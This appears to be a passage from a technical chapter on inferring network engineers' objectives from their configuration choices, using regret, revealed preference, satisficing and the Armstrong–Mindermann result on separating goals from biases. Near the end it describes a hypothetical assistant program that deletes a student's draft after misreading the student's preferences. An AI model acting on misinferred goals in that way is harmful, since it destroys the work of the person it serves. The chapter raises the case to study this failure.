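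Regret also looks smaller if the analyst chooses the weights to minimize it. For the same 100 choices, the regret-minimizing weight of 4/3 gives an average regret of 0.30, compared with 0.40 at the true weight. This minimized regret is a lower bound on how far the engineer fell short of optimal. In sequential problems, it matters whether ε applies to the weekly loss or to the discounted total, because a loss of 0.1 a week adds up to 1 when γ is 0.9 and to 10 when γ is 0.99.

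### Dominated settings

One test works without knowing w at all. Suppose that the vendor adds a setting called auto to the original cell, with 13 Mbit/s of throughput and 6 tenths of a percent of dropped calls. Medium beats it on both counts, with 14 and 5. The gap between their scores is

(14 − 5w) − (13 − 6w) = 1 + w

which is positive for every w that isn't negative. Even an engineer who liked dropped calls would not choose auto, because high has more of them and more throughput as well.

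This test works even if the score isn't a weighted sum, because any objective that favors more throughput and fewer dropped calls ranks medium above auto. It also shows that the regret from choosing auto is at least 1 Mbit/s, however little the engineer minds dropped calls. An unusual trade-off between the two indicators therefore can't explain why an engineer picks auto.

A single choice of auto is consistent with the softmax model, which predicts auto in about 12 percent of cases when w = 0.8 and β = 1. But for every non-negative w and positive β, the model predicts that engineers will choose auto less often than medium, so a long record of them choosing auto more often would count against the model.

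### Settings that no weight makes best

A setting can avoid being dominated and still never be the best choice under any weight. Suppose that the engineer stays on medium after the software upgrade that cuts dropped calls at the high setting to 6 tenths of a percent:

| Setting | Throughput | Dropped calls |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 2 |
| Medium | 14 | 5 |
| High | 16 | 6 |

Low still has fewer dropped calls than medium, and high has more, so neither dominates medium. But medium beats low only if w is at most 4/3 and beats high only if w is at least 2, so no w makes medium beat both.

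Medium is not the best setting for any non-negative w, because a mixture of low and high does better. An engineer who set a quarter of such cells to low and the rest to high would average 5 tenths of a percent of dropped calls, the same as medium, but 14.5 Mbit/s of throughput instead of 14. In general, a setting can be best for some non-negative w only if no mixture of the others delivers more throughput with no more dropped calls. Medium's regret is smallest at w = 3/2, where it equals the mixture's advantage of 0.5 Mbit/s.

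Failing this test is weaker evidence of a mistake than choosing a dominated setting. Medium is the right choice for an engineer who wants as much throughput as possible with no more than 0.5% of calls dropped. It might also be right for an engineer to whom each additional dropped call matters more than the last. Engineers at one large operator monitor a quality index that is a sum of exponentials of the indicators, so an engineer who maximized it perfectly could fail a test based on a weighted sum of the indicators.

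### Choices that contradict each other

Choices that are each optimal for some w may not all be optimal for the same w. Suppose the engineer who chose medium in the original cell also configures a second cell with only two options. Low gives 10 Mbit/s and 2 tenths of a percent of dropped calls, and high gives 16 Mbit/s and 5 tenths. The engineer chooses low, which is optimal only if w is at least 2, but medium was optimal in the original cell only if w was at most 4/3. If the engineer has the same w for both cells, at least one of the two choices has a regret of 1 Mbit/s or more.

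No objective that favors throughput, however flexible, can produce both of the engineer's choices. In the original cell, the engineer chose (14, 5) over (10, 2), and in the other, (10, 2) over (16, 5). But (16, 5) is better than (14, 5) because it has more throughput and the same dropped calls, so the preferences form a cycle.

Economists test shoppers for cycles of this kind. A purchase is revealed preferred to another bundle of goods if the shopper could have afforded that bundle at the same prices. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) states Sydney Afriat's theorem that a continuous and increasing objective can explain a set of purchases if and only if they satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference. This axiom rules out cycles in the shopper's revealed preferences.

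The theorem would apply to an engineer who divides a fixed capacity between two services, video and data. Suppose each cell has 10 units of capacity. In the first cell, a unit of video traffic takes 2 units of capacity and a unit of data traffic takes 1, and the engineer plans for 4 units of video and 2 of data. In the second, the requirements are reversed, and the engineer plans for 2 units of video and 4 of data. In each cell, the chosen plan uses all 10 units of capacity, while the other cell's plan would have used 8 and left room for more traffic. The engineer has therefore chosen each plan over the other when both fit within the capacity.

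Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious such violations are. An alternative counts as rejected only if it would have used no more than a fraction e of the units the chosen one used, and the index is the largest e at which the violations disappear. Here it is 0.8, because each alternative would have used 8 of the 10 units. An index of 1 means the choices are consistent.

*On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021) questions the common interpretation of the index, under which the engineer wasted 20 percent of the capacity, and shows that a person with less stable preferences than someone else can have the better score. One reason for caution is that the index depends on the options a person faces. If the two services had needed 1.1 units and 1 unit of capacity, and the cells had been just large enough for the same two plans, the index would have been 0.97, even though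 the engineer's reversal would have been just as complete. *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency index* instead interprets the index as reflecting how different two alternatives must be before a person can tell them apart.

Passing a consistency test may also be weak evidence of skill. The original cell and the second site from earlier, which offered 1 Mbit/s for each extra tenth of a percent of dropped calls, together allow nine pairs of choices, and five of them fit some w. An engineer who picked both settings at random would pass more than half the time, so an analyst should calculate that pass rate before relying on the test.

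### Predicting new choices

The remaining test is to infer the objective from some choices and use it to predict others. The natural benchmark is a program that copies what engineers did in similar cells. It is hard to beat in familiar conditions, where AT&T's copying tool agreed with the existing configuration 96 percent of the time. But matching it proves little, because the logarithmic reward makes exactly the same predictions as copying as long as conditions stay the same.

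Rawat and Rust cite a 2008 study by Brian Ziebart and colleagues that applied IRL to the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers and correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the paths in a held-out sample. This is good evidence that the model captured regularities in the drivers' behavior, but weaker evidence about their objective, because a program that stored common routes would also predict some of the paths correctly.

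A change in conditions gives a more demanding test. Rawat and Rust mention that Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin estimated a model from the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group's behavior would change. Copying the control group would have predicted no change. The upgrade to the high setting could provide the same kind of test for engineers, because the inferred interval for w predicts a switch and copying doesn't.

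An analyst could run this test on existing logs by fitting the weights to choices made before an upgrade and predicting those made after it. Holding out random cells would be easier but less useful, since neighboring cells often share a rulebook and the same engineers. If copying predicts the later choices better than the inferred objective does, the engineers may be acting from habit, or the objective may be wrong.

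Good predictions don't guarantee that the objective has the right form. Keshavarz and colleagues simulated a consumer buying five products at 200 sets of prices. They fitted a quadratic objective although the true one wasn't quadratic. Its predictions were off by 5.4 percent on the data used for fitting and by 6 percent on new data. That may be accurate enough for setting prices within the same range.

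### A mistake or a missing objective

When a choice fails one of these tests, either the engineer made a mistake or the model left something out. The table gives an example of each explanation for the failures above, and evidence that could help decide between them.

| Failure | Possible mistake | Possible omission | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto chosen over medium | The engineer never compared them | Auto needs less upkeep | Whether auto is more common at remote sites |
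| Medium kept after the upgrade | The engineer missed the upgrade | A limit on dropped calls | Whether other cells stay within the same limit |
| Medium in one cell, low in another | The engineer was careless in one cell | The second cell serves a hospital | Choices in other cells near hospitals |
| Copying predicts better | The engineer acts from habit | Each change carries a penalty | Choices when a cell is new and has no old setting |

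The most direct test is to show the engineer the comparison. An engineer who didn't know that medium beats auto on both counts should switch after seeing the figures, whereas one with another reason for choosing auto should keep it and be able to give that reason, as AT&T's engineers did when they cited local terrain. The reason may still be an excuse made up afterwards, so the analyst should add it to the model as a feature and check whether it predicts choices in cells other than those that suggested it. If it doesn't, the feature only helps the model fit the choices it had failed to explain.

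Raising the stakes is of limited help in distinguishing mistakes from preferences. If medium's advantage over auto grew from 1 Mbit/s to 5, a careless engineer would be more likely to notice it, but an engineer who valued auto's low upkeep would also be more likely to switch to medium. Looking for regular patterns is of limited help too, because mistaken beliefs can produce equally regular patterns. An engineer who wrongly believes that medium overloads a certain type of hardware will avoid medium wherever that hardware is in use.

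The two explanations are easiest to separate when the objective is already known. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis in which Axel Anderson and colleagues assume that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Under that assumption, a missing objective can't explain the players' suboptimal serves, which the researchers attribute to distorted beliefs about which serves work. Engineers have no agreed score like this, and a theorem about separating goals from biases shows that we can't infer one from their choices alone.

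### Satisficing and the cost of searching

Some engineers may look for a setting that is good enough rather than the best one. In 1955, Herbert Simon proposed that people with limited information and computing ability choose this way, which he later called satisficing. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024) explain in *Simon's bounded rationality* that the person in Simon's model has an aspiration level, such as the lowest price a seller will accept for a house. If offers arrive one at a time, the seller takes the first that meets it. When there are several criteria, an option has to reach a minimum on each.

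An engineer might require at least 12 Mbit/s and at most 0.6% dropped calls. Working upward from low, this engineer rejects low because its throughput falls short, accepts medium and stops. After the upgrade, high also meets both requirements, but the engineer has no reason to look at it. The engineer's choices fail the linear-weight test even though they follow a clear rule, and the earlier interval for w doesn't describe any trade-off the engineer made.

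Satisficing can make the choice depend on where the search begins. If the throughput requirement were only 10 Mbit/s, an engineer who started at the low setting in the original cell would stay there, while one who started at high would move down to medium and stop. An engineer who compared all three settings would choose the same one regardless of the starting point. If markets with different rule-book defaults end up with different settings in otherwise similar cells, the engineers probably did not compare every option.

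But stopping early can also be optimal if searching is costly. Suppose that each trial costs c points and that untried settings are equally likely to score anything from 0 to 12. If the best score so far is z, the next trial has a chance of (12 − z)/12 of beating it, by (12 − z)/2 on average. The expected gain is therefore

(12 − z)² / 24

With c = 2/3, the gain equals the cost at z = 8, so the best plan is to stop at the first setting that scores 8 or more. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 8 does the same. Every aspiration level between 0 and 12 is optimal for some search cost, so we could not tell the two engineers apart even with a complete log of trials from these conditions.

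Changing the penalty for each trial might distinguish an optimizing engineer from a satisficer. If a new tool cut the penalty from 2/3 of a point to 1/6, the optimizer would keep trying settings until one scored at least 10, while a satisficer with a fixed aspiration level would still stop at 8. Widening the range of possible scores is a less clear test. If untried settings could score up to 24, the optimizer's threshold would rise to about 18, but a satisficer's might rise too. Giarlotta and Petralia explain that aspiration levels in Simon's model adjust with experience. For example, a house seller who receives many offers just below the acceptable price may raise it, and one who receives only low bids may reduce it. If we also let aspirations depend directly on the penalty for each trial, the two theories can make the same predictions in every case.

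Some IRL methods account for the effort of paying attention. Rawat and Rust describe a 2020 model by William Hoiles and colleagues in which people first choose how much information to acquire and then act on it. Hoiles and colleagues applied the model to YouTube comments. Their method tests whether some combination of a reward function and an information cost can explain people's choices, and estimates both. Rawat and Rust say there is still relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who satisfice, or on whether such people hold irrational beliefs or are unable to optimize.

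An operator that wants to automate the work needs to know which explanation is right. If engineers stop at medium because trials are slow, software that can evaluate settings quickly should keep searching for the higher throughput the engineers would have wanted. If they stop because they gain nothing from throughput above 12 Mbit/s, the extra throughput isn't worth even a small increase in dropped calls.

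## How good engineers' configurations turn out to be

To calculate an engineer's regret, a researcher has to know what the engineer wanted and which available setting was best. Studies of real systems rarely establish either, and instead compare engineers' settings with those chosen by colleagues or found by an automatic tool. Many settings can be improved by some measure, but the tool may have optimized for something the engineer wasn't pursuing, or worked without constraints the engineer faced.

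### What AT&T's engineers thought of the mismatches

AT&T's copying tool matched the existing configuration 96 percent of the time, but that figure measures how similar engineers' settings are, not how well they perform. If every engineer in a market had adopted the same poor value, the tool would have scored 100 percent. It would also score well on parameters that engineers seldom change, because if 95 percent of carriers keep a default, a program that always guesses the default is right 95 percent of the time. Mahimkar and colleagues found that the tool was less accurate for parameters with more distinct values in use.

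The other 4 percent are more informative about the engineers. Mahimkar and colleagues gave 54,915 of these mismatches to engineers in several markets, who spent days labeling them.

| Engineers' verdict | Mismatches | Share | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's value is better | 15,241 | 28% | Old trials had left poor values in place |
| Keep the existing value | 3,075 | 6% | Terrain or signal propagation, or a trial still under way |
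| Can't tell | 36,599 | 67% | Only a trial would show whether performance improves |

When the engineers reached a verdict, they preferred the tool's value in 83 percent of cases, and AT&T then changed those settings. The engineers were agreeing that there was no good reason for the old value. The tool gave them no forecast of better service, because it doesn't model performance.

The undecided cases outnumber these leftovers, so they are a bigger problem for IRL. An engineer who doesn't know whether the neighbors' value would work better hasn't rejected it, but an analyst who assumes that each existing value beat the alternatives would count 36,599 rejections.

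If the sample is representative, the values that engineers agreed to replace make up about 1 percent of all the values the tool checked. Even if every undecided case were an improvement, the share would be under 4 percent. The true share of poor settings could be higher, because the tool flags only values that differ from those on similar carriers and so can't detect a mistake made across a whole area.

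AT&T also used the tool for two months on 1,251 new carriers. The tool recommended changes to the contractors' initial settings on 143 of them, and the changes went through on 114, altering 1,102 values. Mahimkar and colleagues say both the engineers' manual tuning and the tool converge to near-optimal values. They didn't test this against measured performance, and they list performance feedback as future work.

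### Improvements by the operator's own measure

The tool that Ge and colleagues built finds changes that improved the operator's measured quality index at some sites and recommends them for similar sites that don't have them yet. The operator tried more than 210,000 recommended changes in 17 markets, and the trade-off between performance indicators improved at more than 80 percent of locations. Engineers at this company tune the network with the same index, so a difference in goals is less likely to explain the improvement here than in most comparisons.

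The 80 percent figure covers only locations where the tool predicted an improvement, so it doesn't describe the whole network. It also doesn't measure how large the improvements were. The better settings came from other engineers, who had already tried them elsewhere. Each engineer may have chosen well among the values they knew about, while the company was slow to spread what any of them learned.

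Some settings have no record of success because no engineer has tried them. Xue and colleagues attribute this to caution, but an untried setting isn't necessarily a good one. *CausalTune*, the extended version of their work, reports ten months of data from a million cells and improvements in performance indicators up to three times those of competing tools (abstract in ACM SIGCOMM's *Program Details*, August 2026). These improvements are estimated from records held back from training and compared with those of other tools, so they don't show how far engineers' own settings fall short.

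*CausalTune* also treats agreement with expert engineers as evidence that a recommendation is safe, and its recommendations agree with theirs four times as often as those of the competing tools. The abstract describes the engineers' own exploration as sparse and biased, but this use of their judgment is still reasonable because people can be good at recognizing a dangerous setting without being good at finding the best one.

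### Database administrators and automatic tuners

A modern database has hundreds of parameters for memory, logging and other functions, and for about a decade researchers have been comparing the settings chosen by software with those chosen by administrators. In 2017, Dana Van Aken, Andrew Pavlo and colleagues reported that their tuner OtterTune, which learns from earlier tuning sessions, produced configurations about as good as an expert administrator's on standard benchmarks. In a 2021 study closer to ordinary practice, Van Aken and colleagues replayed a real workload on a company's Oracle database and found settings that improved performance by 45 percent over the company's own configuration.

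These results suggest that an expert who concentrates on one benchmark can nearly match a tuner, while the settings a company uses may be much further from the best. But the 2021 figure comes from a single application, and the company's administrators were not competing to make that workload run as fast as possible.

Newer systems use language models to find tuning advice, so researchers can test what experts write down. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PLRTune*, examined hints of the kind that an earlier system, DB-BERT, extracts from manuals, engineering blogs and online discussions. They ran three standard workloads on two databases and compared performance in trials with and without each hint. For MySQL, 17 of the 30 parameters with hints were associated with worse performance, and the tuner never used another 4. For PostgreSQL, 13 of 24 were either associated with worse performance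 or never used.

This doesn't mean that most expert advice is wrong, because Yang and colleagues averaged over read-only, write-only and mixed workloads. A hint that helps one of them and hurts the other two would count as harmful, but an administrator who knows the workload would presumably apply it only where it helps. The hints were also a good starting point. On the mixed MySQL workload, they quickly raised the performance score to about 144, where it leveled off, and further automatic tuning raised it to about 170.

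Written advice also falls short because it's too general. *Why Database Manuals Are Not Enough* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of MySQL's main memory buffer. Experts advise setting it to 70 to 80 percent of the machine's memory, but the best value for a particular workload can lie outside that range. For more than half of the parameters, a system that reads manuals found no useful range narrower than the permitted one.

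Zhang and colleagues had a language model read the database's source code instead. For example, one parameter sets how long a waiting task pauses before checking again whether a lock is free. The manual gives no reliable value for it, but the code shows which functions it affects, and the right adjustment depends on where the processor is spending its time. Their tuner performed 19.9 percent better than the next-best one. Yang and colleagues report that theirs beat the best alternative on each workload by an average of 9.5 percent. Both figures compare tuners with each other, so they don't measure how well administrators do.

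The tuners in both studies optimize for speed. Administrators want speed too, but they won't sacrifice everything else for it. For example, a MySQL setting determines whether the database saves each completed transaction to disk immediately or up to about a second later. Waiting makes the database faster, but a crash can then lose the last second of transactions. A tuner scored only on speed will choose to wait if it can change this setting. An administrator at a bank would be right to save transactions immediately, even though the database would then be slower than with the tuner's configuration.

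### One setting for every visitor

Web servers often run with predefined settings, some of which determine how fast a server starts sending data to a visitor. *ConfigTron* (2019) tunes such settings separately for different network conditions, which improved page load times by as much as 19 percent. In *Config-Snob*, Bin-Yahya, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on a Huawei production system handling 3 to 19 million requests a day. Their software groups visitors by features such as city and internet provider, then searches for good settings for each group. Compared with the default, the software cut the mean time to complete a request by 15 to 36 percent and the median by 62 to 70 percent.

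The goal, a faster website, is uncontroversial. But the default is a poor proxy for an engineer's choice, because it may never have been tuned for that server. The software can also give different visitors different settings, which is an advantage unrelated to judgment.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that half of a site's visitors have fast connections and half have slow ones, and that a page takes the following number of seconds to load:

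| Setting | Fast connection | Slow connection | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Moderate | 1.4 | 2.6 | **2.0** |
| Cautious | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

An engineer who must pick one setting for everybody should pick moderate, which averages 2.0 seconds. Software that can use aggressive for fast connections and cautious for slow ones averages 1.6 seconds, an improvement of 20 percent. The engineer's choice was still optimal for someone limited to one setting, but an analyst who overlooked that limit would calculate a regret of 0.4 seconds and might blame the engineer for it.

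### Reserved capacity in data centers

Engineers who run a program in a large data center usually reserve processor time and memory for it. The program can crash if they reserve too little memory, and any surplus sits idle. Google's Autopilot sets these amounts automatically from records of past use. Krzysztof Rzadca and colleagues reported in 2020 that manually configured jobs left 46 percent of their reserved resources unused, compared with 23 percent for jobs under Autopilot.

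The manual limits look like a dominated choice, since Autopilot reserved less spare capacity and also cut the number of jobs severely affected by running out of memory by a factor of ten. A stronger preference for safety could explain why engineers reserved more, but not why they also had more crashes.

Part of the gap may not be the engineers' fault. Teams may have kept manual control of the jobs whose needs were hardest to predict, which would make manual limits look worse than they are. Autopilot can also adjust a limit whenever usage changes, while an engineer who sets it once has to cover every peak until the next review. Some of the unused capacity therefore saved engineers from having to adjust limits frequently.

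### Defaults and rare reviews

In the cellular and web-server studies, many of the improvable settings were ones nobody had examined recently. They included defaults and, at AT&T, values that engineers had tried and forgotten to remove. Whether this neglect is a mistake depends on how much work a review takes and how often it finds a setting to improve.

If about 1 percent of values need correcting, as AT&T's figures roughly suggest, an engineer who checked values at random would have to check roughly 90 to find one. Every carrier has hundreds of parameters, so leaving most of them alone is sensible. Once a tool has listed the mismatches, more than a quarter of them are worth changing, and ignoring the list would be much harder to defend. Leaving the same value unchanged can therefore be reasonable before the engineer has the tool and a mistake afterward.

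Keeping defaults can also make settings more consistent, which makes them easier to maintain and unusual faults easier to spot. An engineer who keeps a default for this reason accepts slightly worse performance in return for less work later.

### Slow and noisy feedback

Patel and colleagues report that engineers make thousands of tuning attempts a week, on average, in mid-size North American cities. But according to Ge and colleagues, judging a single change takes days, because performance varies with the time of day and the day of the week.

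In the load-balancing example with w = 1, medium scores 9, low scores 8 and high scores 5. Suppose weather and traffic move each week's score up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 3 points. An engineer runs two settings for equal periods and keeps whichever scored better. The table shows how often the engineer keeps the worse setting.

| Weeks on each setting | Keeps low instead of medium | Keeps high instead of medium |
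|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 17% |
| 4 | 32% | 3% |
| 16 | 17% | under 0.1% |

After four weeks on each setting, an engineer can reject the high setting almost every time, but the choice between low and medium is still not much better than chance. An engineer who learns this way will usually avoid bad settings but won't reliably find the best one.

By pooling results from many sites, the people who write a national rule-book can detect small differences that an engineer with a few cells can't. If 100 similar cells each ran the low and medium settings for a week, and the disturbances at each cell were independent, the wrong setting would have the better average only about 1 percent of the time. Disturbances that affect all the cells at once would not average out.

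An engineer can choose the wrong setting after a fair trial without being careless. The engineer may have used all the information available, and the extra point might not justify running each setting for 16 weeks. When Patel and colleagues applied their prediction tool to past changes that had significantly affected throughput, it identified with 70 to 85 percent accuracy which ones had made performance worse. Better use of the company's records could have prevented some of these mistakes, but the engineers didn't have that analysis when they made the changes.

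### Blame for outages

Trying a new setting on a live system can also do harm. *OPPerTune*, which describes a tuning service at Microsoft, warns that this may slow an application down or disrupt it. Ge and colleagues add that a severe drop in quality can drive customers away. Users notice an outage at once, and the culprit is often obvious, but hardly anybody notices that a cell could be 5 percent faster.

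The ability to undo a change makes ordinary caution less persuasive as a reason not to experiment. Suppose a new setting has an 80 percent chance of improving the weekly score by 1 point and a 20 percent chance of lowering it by 2, in which case the engineer restores the old setting after a week. With a discount factor of 0.9, a permanent gain of 1 point a week is worth 10 points, so the trial is worth

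0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6 points

An engineer who expects more blame for a loss than credit for a gain should still run the trial, unless losing a point matters to them more than 20 times as much as gaining one. This calculation leaves out disasters and assumes that engineers can recognize a failure within a week, which noisy feedback often prevents. If one trial in a thousand causes an outage that loses 10,000 points, the expected loss from outages is 10 points per trial, and refusing the trial is the right decision. Engineers' caution can therefore depend on the probability of an event that most of them have never seen.

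Blame for crashes can also make an engineer's interests differ from the company's. For example, a program might need 50 GB of memory in 99 weeks out of 100 but 90 GB in the other week, and crash if it runs short. Reserving 90 GB ties up an extra 40 GB every week to prevent one crash every 100 weeks. This is worthwhile if avoiding a crash is worth at least 4,000 GB of memory for a week. If the company values it at only 2,000 GB, it should reserve 50 GB and accept the occasional crash.

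The engineer may see it differently, because the crash would be their fault and the memory comes out of a shared budget. If they count only a quarter of the memory's price, the extra 40 GB costs them the equivalent of 10 GB a week, while the crashes it prevents would cost an average of 20 a week. They therefore reserve 90 GB, of which 44 percent is idle in an ordinary week. This choice is optimal for the engineer but wastes the company's money. An analyst who assumed the engineer counts the full price of memory would infer that a crash costs the engineer at least 4,000, double the company's figure.

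### When experience leads to good choices

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long held opposing views on expert intuition, published a joint article on when to trust it. Kahneman had documented errors in expert judgment, while Klein had studied people such as firefighters who make good decisions under pressure. They agreed that the situation has to be regular enough for what the expert can see to predict what will happen, and that the expert needs long practice with quick, clear feedback to learn those regularities. Long-range political forecasts fail the first condition, no matter how experienced the forecaster is.

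Configuration work only partly meets these conditions. The direction of a familiar effect, such as that of transmit power on signal strength, is fairly regular, and engineers see it often enough to learn it. The size of the effect on throughput varies much more from one cell to the next, and engineers get worse feedback on it. We should therefore expect engineers to be better at judging which way to move a setting than how far to move it.

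Settings that guard against rare failures are the hardest to learn from experience. An engineer who goes five years without an outage can't tell whether the safety margin was just large enough or three times too large. With new equipment, the difficulty is that nobody has had time to learn whatever regularities exist. AT&T's tool has the same limitation, because it can't recommend settings for a kind of hardware or frequency that isn't yet in the network.

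Kahneman and Klein also warned that experts' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy, and that someone can be skilled at one part of a job and not at another. Asking engineers how sure they are is therefore less useful than checking how they learned what a setting does. An analyst could keep only the choices where the engineer had tried at least two values at similar sites and seen the results of each. Among these, small regret is most plausible when effects appear within days and the differences between settings are large compared with the usual variation.

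Harold Zurcher's bus engines are an intermediate case. A mechanic soon finds out whether a noisy engine was about to fail, so Zurcher had a good chance to learn which engines needed attention. The best mileage for replacing an engine would have been harder to learn, because replacements were rare and Zurcher never saw what the same engine would have cost if he had replaced it 20,000 miles earlier.

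## Inferring the objective when engineers make mistakes

Some of an engineer's mistakes are random, such as clicking the wrong menu entry. Others are systematic, such as avoiding a setting because of a false belief about what it does. The softmax model accounts for random mistakes, but an analyst who uses it will interpret systematic ones as preferences.

### Random errors

In the softmax model, the rationality parameter β accounts for random error. Assuming the wrong β does little harm, because it multiplies the estimated weights on throughput and dropped calls by the same factor, so their ratio, w, is still right.

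Assuming that people make no errors can do much more damage. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) simulated people moving around a grid to reach rewards, inferred the rewards from the movements, and measured how much true reward a planner could earn by pursuing the inferred ones. When the simulated people chose by softmax, software that assumed softmax choices earned 90.7 percent of the maximum, while software that assumed perfect choices earned 8.5 percent.

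*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that this difference between the two assumptions holds more generally. An analyst who assumes optimal choices has no guarantee of finding the best actions if the person departs from optimal behavior in any way. An analyst who uses the version of the softmax model with the ordinary Bellman equation will still find them if the person takes every action sometimes and the best action in each state most often.

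However, finding the best setting for one cell is easier than finding w. Suppose an engineer with w = 0.8 always means to choose medium in the original load-balancing cell, but high is the next entry in the menu. In 100 similar cells, the engineer sets 79 to medium, 20 to high by accident and 1 to low. Fitting the softmax model to these choices gives β = 1.69 and w = 0.47. Medium is the best setting at both 0.47 and 0.8, so the analyst's recommendation for this cell is correct. But after the smaller of the two software upgrades, high is better than medium for any w below 2/3, so the analyst would recommend high even though the engineer should stay on medium.

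The softmax model therefore recovers w only if errors follow the pattern it assumes, in which worse options attract fewer of them.

### A mistaken belief about one setting

Suppose an engineer with w = 0.4 thinks the high setting drops 1.1% of calls, when in this cell it drops 0.9%.

| Setting | Throughput | Dropped calls | Score if w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 2 | 9.2 |
| Medium | 14 | 5 | 12 |
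| High, as the engineer believes | 16 | 11 | 11.6 |
| High, in fact | 16 | 9 | 12.4 |

The engineer chooses medium and loses 0.4 points by their own objective. An analyst who knows the true figure reasons that medium must have scored at least as well as high:

14 − 5w ≥ 16 − 9w, so w ≥ 1/2

Together with the comparison with low, this puts w between 1/2 and 4/3, which excludes the true value. The analyst went wrong by using better information than the engineer had. Rawat and Rust say that both IRL and dynamic discrete choice aim to infer what people want, assuming that they maximize reward given their own beliefs, as the engineer did.

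The softmax model doesn't correct the error. If the engineer chooses by softmax with β = 1 and the same false belief, 1,000 similar cells would have about 35 on low, 578 on medium and 387 on high. Using the true figures, the analyst would get best-fit estimates of w = 0.58 and β = 1.24, and so would overestimate both how much the engineer minds dropped calls and how carefully they choose. These estimates fit the record perfectly, so the analyst couldn't detect the problem from it, and more cells would only make the estimate of 0.58 more precise.

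Choices in other cells might expose the error if the engineer's beliefs about those cells are accurate, because those choices would point to w = 0.4. But suppose that the engineer overestimates dropped calls by a quarter at every setting in every cell. The score they maximize is then

throughput − 0.4 × (1.25 × dropped calls) = throughput − 0.5 × dropped calls

and they will choose exactly like a well-informed engineer with w = 0.5. No record of choices, however varied the cells, can tell the two apart.

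### Why behavior can't separate goals from mistakes

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann generalized this problem to every kind of mistake in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's skill, false beliefs and bad habits. An analyst sees only the policy and tries to infer the reward function and the planner from it.

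They prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy.

The table applies this to an engineer who chose the medium setting in the cell where the high setting drops 0.9%. All four explanations fit the choice.

| What the engineer wants | How the engineer chooses | Best setting for this engineer |
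|---|---|---|
| A high score with w = 0.8 | Picks the best setting, using correct figures | Medium |
| A high score with w = 0.4 | Picks the best setting, but overestimates dropped calls at high | High |
| A low score with w = 0.8 | Picks the worst setting for this goal | Low |
| Nothing in particular | Always picks medium | Any |

Software that tried to help this engineer could justify any of the three settings. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues showing that, whatever software does without knowing the goal, its regret for some goal is at least half the largest regret possible for any behavior and any goal.

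This ambiguity is worse than potential shaping, which an analyst can often resolve by watching the same person in different environments. Even if the analyst observes the person's policy in every environment, the planner that ignores the reward function will still reproduce it.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

One might object that the planner in the proof is absurd, and that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out both the planner and the reward function. They then argue as follows:

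1. Any explanation that fits already contains the policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces it. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than a program for the policy alone.
2. A few extra lines turn the policy into a complete explanation. One way is to pair a reward of zero with a planner that always produces the policy. Another is to give a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. These absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest possible.
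3. Reversing the sign of the reward function and making the planner pursue the opposite of whatever it receives also takes very little code. Any sensible explanation thus has an opposite that is about as simple.

To conclude that simplicity favors the wrong answer, we would also need to know that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. They argue that a sensible explanation has to specify many details of people's biases, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to define what counts as a mistake, but people from different cultures disagree about this, and one person may answer differently on different occasions.

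A program's length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that expresses the true explanation in one symbol. The argument assumes a language in which the simple operations above are short to write, as they are in ordinary languages. Even if the conjecture is false, the third step still holds, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether a person is pursuing a goal or its opposite.

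### Assumptions about engineers' goals and skill

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share some assumptions they didn't learn from observing behavior, called normative assumptions. An analyst who assumes that engineers want more throughput and fewer dropped calls is making a normative assumption. Few people would dispute it, and it rules out the last two explanations in the table, but it leaves the two that differ in w.

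Assuming that the engineer chose well doesn't identify w either, because medium is the best setting at w = 0.8 and only 0.4 points short of the best at w = 0.4. The analyst can instead allow for a mistake of a certain size. If the engineer's regret may be as much as 0.5, the range for w widens from [1/2, 4/3] to [3/8, 3/2], which includes the true value. The wider range is less useful, and the analyst has to decide how much regret to allow.

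The analyst can infer more by knowing which mistake the engineer makes. If the analyst enters the engineer's figure of 11 into the model instead of the true figure of 9, the choice of medium implies that w is between 1/3 and 4/3, as in the original example. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, reports that some kinds of irrational behavior can make inference easier when the analyst knows which kind it is. In their simulations, wrongly assuming softmax choices harmed inference much more than the irrationality itself did.

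In one of their examples, a person on a grid can plan only four steps ahead, so they walk to a nearby reward without noticing a larger one further away. An analyst who assumes softmax choices concludes that the distant reward can't be worth much more than the near one. Similarly, an engineer who considers only next week's results might leave a congested cell alone, and the analyst would conclude that the engineer doesn't mind congestion.

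Correcting for the wrong mistake can produce an inference just as bad. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, works through the night and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an analyst who attributes the behavior to overvaluing immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing at night. A program designed to help might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

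### Tasks with known goals

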